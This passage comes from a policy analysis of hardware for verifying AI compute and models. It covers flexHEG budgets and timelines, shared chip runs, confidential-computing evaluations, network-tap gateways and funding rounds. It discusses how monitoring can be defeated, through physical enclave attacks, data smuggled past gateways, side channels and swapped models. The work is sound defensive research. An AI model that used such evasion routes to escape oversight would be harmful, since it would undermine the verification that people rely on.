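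Delivery takes about six months to a year after the submission deadline. Tiny Tapeout's current schedule has a deadline of 7 December 2026 for chips made through wafer.space, with delivery to customers on 9 June 2027. Tiny Tapeout expects to ship chips from its September 2026 run at IHP a year after that run's deadline.

These dates often slip. wafer.space promised to send out its Run 1 chips on 15 March 2026, but on 19 April staff were still picking and sorting them (*GF180MCU Run 1*, 2025). The first samples had gone out by 28 May, according to an update from the company's founder (Ansell, *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*, 2026). The factory had needed only 12 weeks. For Run 2, wafer.space set a design deadline of 14 July 2026 and promised delivery early in the fourth quarter (*GF180MCU Run 2*), but Tiny Tapeout doesn't expect to ship its own chips from that run until 12 December, according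 to its schedule.

### The closure of Efabless

A small customer also depends on the company that organises the run. Efabless opened this market with an offer, carried by Business Wire in 2021, of 10 square millimetres at 130 nanometres, with 100 packaged chips and five test boards, for $9,750. It shut down in early 2025, citing "funding challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*.

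When Efabless shut down, its customers already had designs in production. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reported that one Tiny Tapeout run was waiting for packaging and another was still inside the factory. The run waiting for packaging had closed to new designs in September 2024 and reached customers in December 2025, almost 15 months later. The run before it had taken about seven and a half months. The run still in the factory contained 369 designs, and Tiny Tapeout still lists no delivery date for it. Tiny Tapeout cancelled a third run.

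Several replacements appeared within months. Two people from Efabless founded ChipFoundry, which restarted the runs at SkyWater. In September 2025, ChipFoundry (2025) announced that it had bought Efabless's technology, including 15 patents. Tiny Tapeout explained that ChipFoundry's runs go ahead only if customers fill at least half the places. ChipFoundry confirms each run two months before the deadline. wafer.space and Cadence also entered the market in 2025.

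The market recovered and now has more than one seller. But a group that needs chips by a fixed date, for instance to equip inspectors before an agreement takes effect, should probably prepare its design for two factories or allow an extra year. Preparing for two adds cost because each factory has its own building blocks and layout rules.

### How many chips share the cost

The one-off cost per chip is the total divided by the number of chips:

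| Chips made | $20 million project | $100 million project | $1 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 100,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 million | $20 | $100 | $1,000 |

Whether $200 is too much depends on the price of the hardware the chip is attached to. Petrie and Aarne's guess of 1 to 2 per cent extra in normal conditions comes to $300 to $600 on a $30,000 accelerator. A chip that costs $20 million to develop would then break even at about 33,000 to 67,000 units. The $30,000 price is approximate. The accelerators in the Russian smuggling case averaged $37,500, which would lower the break-even range to about 27,000 to 53,000 units.

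These figures all exclude production costs. If each chip cost $100 to make and install (an invented figure), only $200 to $500 of the allowance would remain for development, and the break-even point at $30,000 would rise to between 40,000 and 100,000 units. The allowance also has to cover the enclosure.

A single very large data centre can have 100,000 accelerators, so one willing operator, or one government with authority over an operator, could provide enough demand for a custom chip. A pilot with 1,000 accelerators would be too small, because the development cost alone, per accelerator, would be two thirds of the accelerator's price. Somebody would have to treat that cost as research spending.

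The break-even volume also depends on the allowance. At the 5 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guessed for regulation, the $20 million chip breaks even at about 13,300 units, excluding production costs. They suggest 20 per cent with high-level support, which lowers the volume to about 3,300 units. These percentages are guesses about politics, and they affect the break-even volume more than any likely saving in engineering.

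### The flexHEG budget and timetable

Petrie and Aarne divide their proposed programme into four projects and estimate the work in each:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 |
| Verified record of the computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checking of the rules | 4 to 14 or more |
| Total | 42 to 92 or more |

The estimate for the processor consists of 2 to 4 person-years to study existing network controllers and 10 to 40 to design a new circuit block. The record of the computation needs about 20 person-years for a language that describes workloads and a system to check them, and 4 for tools that translate accelerator programs into that language.

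At $300,000 per person-year, labor would cost roughly $13 million to $28 million. The lower end of the $10 million to $100 million budget therefore looks too small for a team that makes its own chip. Even with the fewest person-years, $10 million would provide only about $238,000 for each, with nothing left for masks. That amount might just cover a project that reprogrammed an existing network controller and skipped the new circuit block. Such a project would need 32 to 52 person-years, or about $10 million to $16 million.

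A programme that develops its own 22-nanometre chip would cost around $25 million to $40 million, including the $12.5 million of non-staff costs from the earlier example. This excludes any second attempt, as well as integration, for which Petrie and Aarne give no person-years. A chip fast enough for the data path may also need a more expensive manufacturing process. The upper end of their budget could cover all of this, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a new accelerator.

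The timetable is tighter than the budget. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimated that deployment could take two to four years if integration was straightforward, so a project that started in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. The enclosure could be ready sooner, as they allow one to three years for a version that uses existing seals, locks and cameras.

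If integration proves difficult, everyone has to wait for the accelerator makers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the changeover would then take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts active work. If that work started in December 2026, the changeover would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The one to four years they allow for new designs is rough, because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules and some sources say major changes take three years.

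The rest of the estimate, the 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to become a small share of total computing power, depends on how fast the industry grows. Petrie and Aarne report that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. If all the growth comes from new designs and nobody scraps old chips, the old ones make up 1 ÷ 2.3ᵗ of the total after *t* years. That's about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. If the annual growth factor fell to 1.5, reaching the same shares would take about 5.5 and 8 years, and the whole estimate would become 6.5 to 12 years. A slowdown in AI investment would therefore give verifiers more time in one sense, but unmonitored hardware would also remain a significant share of the total for longer.

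### Have AI design tools lowered the cost?

AI tools can reduce the work of writing, simulating and laying out a design, but they don't make masks cheaper. If they halved the staff cost in the $20 million example, the total would fall by 19 per cent to $16.25 million, and the break-even point on a $30,000 accelerator would fall to about 27,000 to 54,000 units. A small security chip on a shared run would save a much larger share, because nearly all of its cost is staff. For the team of five above, halving the work would save $1.5 million out of about $3 million.

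It's much less clear that tools have achieved anything like this. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reinforcement-learning method from Google that arranges large blocks on a chip. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, generally did as well or better. Google's researchers objected that the team hadn't first trained the method on earlier chips and had used too little computing power. The dispute was never clearly resolved.

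In the Wilson survey of real projects, the share of chips that worked at the first attempt fell from 24 per cent in 2022 to 14 per cent in 2024. Designs became more complicated over the same period, so AI tools may still have helped, but the decline suggests that any savings from them were too small to offset the extra difficulty.

Both results predate the far more capable coding agents of 2026, so they may not hold for current tools. A convincing test would compare the full cost of developing similar chips with and without AI tools, from first draft to working silicon. Public comparisons of this kind are hard to find. Reports that an AI system wrote a processor in a few hours leave out most of a chip team's costs.

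Small customers now pay much less per chip, mainly because they receive 1,000 chips instead of 100 for almost the same total price. Efabless charged about $97 per packaged chip in 2021, and wafer.space now charges $9.50 for a chip of twice the area on a small board. The wafer.space chip holds about the same amount of logic, because it uses an older process that fits roughly half as many circuits into the same space.

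The designer of a guarantee processor also has to convince reviewers who may distrust them. Writing code faster doesn't help much if people must still read all of it. Writing formal proofs faster might help more, because a simple program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. If AI systems become good at producing such proofs for hardware, they could reduce one of the largest costs of making a chip that strangers will trust, though the factory would still have to build what the proof describes.

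## What a small group can build or buy

A small group can spend a few dollars an hour renting hardware that signs statements about a model, or tens of millions of dollars developing a chip for the same purpose. The table compares seven options. Its prices for accelerators and custom chips come from the smuggling case, wafer.space and Huang's 22-nanometre project. The $4,000 price for a fast FPGA is an assumption by Cankaya and colleagues. The prices for TPMs, microcontrollers, small FPGA boards and rented GPUs are order-of-magnitude estimates, so a buyer would need quotes. The times are also rough and assume a team that already has the skills listed.

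| Option | What it can prove | Adversary it can withstand | Whom the verifier must trust | Entry price | Time to a working system | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Which software started on the host | Remote attackers | Makers of the TPM and processor | Usually comes with the server; otherwise tens of dollars | Days to weeks | Server administration |
| Rented accelerator with an enclave | Which program and model ran | A provider with no physical access | Chipmakers and the cloud firm | About $2 to $10 per GPU-hour | Weeks | Cloud engineering, attestation |
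| Owned accelerator with an enclave | Which program and model ran | Remote attackers; also the owner, if somebody else guards the machine | Chipmakers and the guards | $30,000 to $37,500 per GPU, plus the server | Months | Attestation, hardware maintenance, physical security |
| Security microcontroller | That one device signed certain hashes in a certain order | Thieves and moderately skilled attackers | The chip's maker, the firmware's authors and the source of the hashes | About $5 per chip | One to three months | Embedded programming |
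| FPGA board | What crossed a network link | A covert owner, if every link has a tap and outsiders guard the site | The FPGA's maker and whoever checks its configuration | Hundreds of dollars for a small board; about $4,000 for a fast FPGA | Several months | Digital design, networking |
| Chip from a shared run | That one device with a public design signed certain hashes | Remote attackers; physical security depends on the enclosure | The designers and the factory | $3,000 for 1,000 chips, plus staff | One to three years | Chip design and testing |
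| Full custom chip | What enters and leaves an accelerator at full speed | Possibly a covert state, with a good enclosure | The designers, the factory and everyone who handles the keys | About $20 million or more | Two to four years or longer | A full chip team and help from the accelerator's maker |

### A company proving which model answered

Suppose five people run a legal-advice service on a model with public weights, and want customers to be able to verify that they never substitute a smaller model. The cheapest adequate design is a rented GPU in confidential mode. The program inside the enclave hashes the weights, loads only the expected model, and holds the only key that can decrypt customers' questions. The company publishes the program's source code, with instructions for reproducing its hash. Each customer's software checks the attestation report before sending a question. Customers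 can also hash the public weights themselves, without relying on the company.

At $5 an hour, one GPU costs about $43,800 a year. If confidential mode slows it by 3 to 17 per cent, as in most published inference tests, the company loses capacity worth about $1,300 to $7,400 a year. Two months of an engineer's time to build the system would cost $50,000, at the $300,000 a year assumed for chip designers.

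This design doesn't work for a company that forwards questions to a large provider's API, because none of the four providers that Ansari studied offered customers attestation reports. The company could use its own enclave to prove which model it requested, but not which model the provider ran.

Ansari also found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference that he rated are already supported by commercial technology, but that this readiness depends on the deployer cooperating. Here the deployer is the company under suspicion. Renting the hardware makes the evidence stronger because the company can't physically access the machines.

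The remaining weakness is the cloud firm's staff. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack that defeats Intel's and AMD's enclaves using physical access and a device that costs under $200 to build. The company would have to persuade someone at the cloud firm to carry out the attack, which seems like a lot of effort just to run a cheaper model. A customer that also distrusted the cloud firm, such as a foreign ministry, might have reason to move the service to servers it guards itself.

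Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, argues that verifiers can check typical private companies without special hardware, because these companies generally aren't looking for ways to break rules. This may be true of large training runs. But a company that swaps in a cheaper model saves money on every request, and customers struggle to notice, so a few weeks' work on an enclave seems reasonable.

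### An evaluator testing a secret model

A non-profit evaluator has 1,000 secret test questions, and a developer has a secret model. The developer worries that the evaluator will copy the weights, and the evaluator worries that the developer will train the model on the questions. According to the think tank IFP, evaluations today can require developers to hand over the model, but an evaluator without that access can't be confident which model it tested.

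The cheapest adequate design is a confidential server with eight GPUs, rented from a cloud firm that neither side controls:

1. Both sides review the evaluation program and agree on its hash.
2. The server starts the program and sends an attestation report to each side.
3. The developer releases the key to the encrypted weights, and the evaluator releases the key to the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and signs the results, together with the hashes of the model and questions.
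5. The program deletes the model and questions.

Eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of memory in total, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. At $5 per GPU-hour, 100 hours of testing on all eight would cost $4,000. Reviewing the test program would probably cost more, because a mistake in the program could leak either side's secrets. If the program releases one byte per question, a test with 1,000 questions releases only 1,000 bytes, far too little to carry the weights. An evaluator who has to read the full answers learns about as much as an ordinary API user who asks the same questions.

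Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot shows that at least one leading developer was willing to try the approach. Public measurements of the approach's overhead are hard to find. The loss of about 3 per cent that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s is probably the closest guide, but they didn't run a safety evaluation.

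Outsiders may also want to check the result. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a system in which enclaves issue certificates about confidential models and datasets, and third parties can verify those certificates. A regulator could check a test score without seeing the model or the questions. A certificate can also cover facts about a computation that nobody could reproduce later, such as its location or energy use.

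The design's main weakness is that the developer can submit one model for testing and deploy another. The certificate contains the tested model's hash, but most API providers offer no report to compare it with. Models too large for one server are also a problem, because confidential mode blocks the fast route between GPUs in different servers.

Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training frontier models, so they might refuse to upload the weights to another company's cloud. That would justify buying a server and putting it in a room with seals and cameras that both sides control. Eight GPUs at $37,500 each cost $300,000, which would pay for 7,500 hours on the rented server, or more than ten months of continuous testing. The developer may offer a server in its own data centre instead. The evaluator would need to guard that server before trusting its reports, because the developer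 could use its physical access to forge them.

### A prototype for agreements between states

A research team of ten can find out whether a design works, but it can't build hardware that the United States and China would both accept straight away. The cheapest adequate choice is a network tap, which doesn't require a chip that both countries trust.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration needs only one inference server, an FPGA-based gateway and a verification server. They expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. Five engineers for four months would cost $500,000. If each server had one GPU, two GPUs at $37,500 each and two FPGAs at $4,000 each would add $83,000, not counting the rest of the servers or the optical parts. The other five people could try to smuggle data past the gateway.

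The team would first have to increase the speed, because the existing simulation handles only 39 megabits a second. Better software might be enough for an early version. Cankaya and colleagues cite Google's Espresso network, in which one ordinary server processed 37 gigabits a second, almost 950 times as much. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares hashing on ordinary processors and on network cards with their own processors. For faster links, Cankaya and colleagues point to the FPGA taps in stock-trading networks, which can interpret and timestamp traffic at 800 gigabits a second.

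A team more interested in enclosures could start from the flexHEG proof of concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build it from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Ten units would cost under $50,000, so the team could give several to outside attackers to break. The prototype wasn't meant to meet all of the proposal's security requirements.

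Data could still leave the building by other routes, without passing through the tap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for blocking these routes would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored cluster. The design combines cheap enclosures, sensors and jamming with guards and unannounced inspections. The estimate comes from a three-week research sprint, so the team would need to test it before promising that figure to a government.

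Two results would together justify a larger programme: outside attackers fail to get useful amounts of data past the gateway at full network speed, and a data-centre operator agrees to host a trial. Without an operator, a multimillion-dollar budget could produce a better prototype but no evidence about how it works in a real data centre.

### Whether to make a chip instead

Making a custom chip is tempting because a team can publish its design, whereas outsiders can't audit commercial security chips. A shared production run also costs only a few thousand dollars.

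Commercial parts are easier for outsiders to audit than they used to be. Some commercial products now use chips based on the open OpenTitan design, and a team can publish the configuration it loads onto an FPGA.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. The chip's owner couldn't fix a hidden circuit with a software update. An old manufacturing process helps because it lets infrared imaging check more of the chip.

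A small group can afford the production run, but paying five people for two years costs $3 million, about 1,000 times the price of the smallest order from wafer.space.

The argument works well for research. A team testing whether strangers can verify a chip needs chips to give them, and with 1,000 copies it can let them destroy many. The argument also works for a slow device that signs hashes. A tap on a 100-gigabit link that hashes 1,500-byte packets in groups of 150 would produce about 55,600 hashes, or 1.8 MB, per second. A simple SHA-256 circuit processes roughly one byte per clock cycle, so a single circuit running at 50 MHz could combine these hashes into a Merkle tree. The chip would then need to sign only one root per second.

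The same chip couldn't hash the original traffic. Hashing the link's 12.5 GB a second would take about 250 of these circuits and much faster connections than a 180-nanometre chip can offer. A separate device would have to compute the hashes, and the verifier would have to trust or cross-check that device. For the signing alone, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends a dedicated hardware security module. It adds that many AI chips can already sign messages, although it is unclear how well they resist attack.

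Certification is another obstacle if the group wants to sell the chip, and a redesigned chip would probably have to be evaluated again. A group that needs a faster chip also has too few accelerators to spread the cost over, since $20 million divided among 100 accelerators is $200,000 each.

Access to the accelerator is the hardest problem because money alone won't solve it. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for a licence-checking circuit with fewer than 40,000 transistors, repeated 10,000 times across an accelerator. Together, the copies would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. A small team could design such a circuit and test one copy on a shared manufacturing run, but only Nvidia can put it into an Nvidia GPU.

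A small group should usually buy the parts for a working service and make a chip only when the chip itself is the subject of the research. If the group wants to influence future accelerators, an open circuit design that manufacturers can adopt is probably more useful than a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne recommend such a design for network controllers.

### What small teams have built, and who paid

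The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the largest published round of flexHEG grants. Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson funded the round. The table converts the recommended grants into person-years at $300,000 each.

| Recipient | Recommended grant | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil, two projects | $1,342,000 | 4.5 |
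| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | 4.1 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | 1.7 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | 1.5 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | 0.9 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | 0.8 |
| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | $4,099,000 | 13.7 |

The fund warned that some of these grants might not go ahead. Even if all of them did, they would cover only 15 to 33 per cent of the 42 to 92 person-years that Petrie and Aarne estimated for a full flexHEG programme. University researchers may cost less than $300,000 a year, in which case the grants would cover a somewhat larger share.

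Amodo Design has since tested memory wipes on H200s, compared types of network tap and benchmarked hashing. These are useful results for a small firm, but they concern separate parts of a system. TamperSec is developing an enclosure for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on LessWrong, Jonathan H claims that the enclosure prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. Independent tests of that claim are hard to find.

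Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million for prototypes, enclosures and attacks on them. It preferred designs that work through firmware updates or retrofitted parts, and suggested competitions in which some teams build a device and others try to break it. It also considered a further $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would produce working flexHEGs within two to three years. That plan looks optimistic, since $10 million pays for about 33 person-years and leaves nothing for making chips.

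IFP proposes a larger public programme of around $30 million over three years. It doesn't expect the market to build the technology, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. It also expects scattered academic grants to be slow and to produce work with little relevance to frontier hardware. The programme would aim to demonstrate a mature prototype in realistic conditions and leave the rest to industry. That budget could cover the lower estimate of 42 person-years ($12.6 million) and the $12.5 million in masks and other non-staff costs of a 22-nanometre chip. The remaining $4.9 million wouldn't pay for a second attempt.

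These projects have needed different amounts of help from chipmakers. Enclave-based evaluations can use features that Nvidia, Intel and AMD already sell. A monitoring prototype can use Nvidia's support for outside devices that read a GPU's memory directly, as long as confidential mode is off. An early prototype for checking chips' locations was reliable only if the server's CPU could be trusted, and Longview wanted a version that signed its replies in Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now includes attestation for its newer GPUs.

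Projects that need new firmware on the accelerator depend on the manufacturer to sign it, and there is little public evidence that any small team has obtained such a signature. Petrie and Aarne say that accelerator designers could speed up the work dramatically by sharing information or joining the development. They suggest that teams expecting little help work on less disruptive parts, such as the module that manages the server, even though an attacker can deceive that module more easily.
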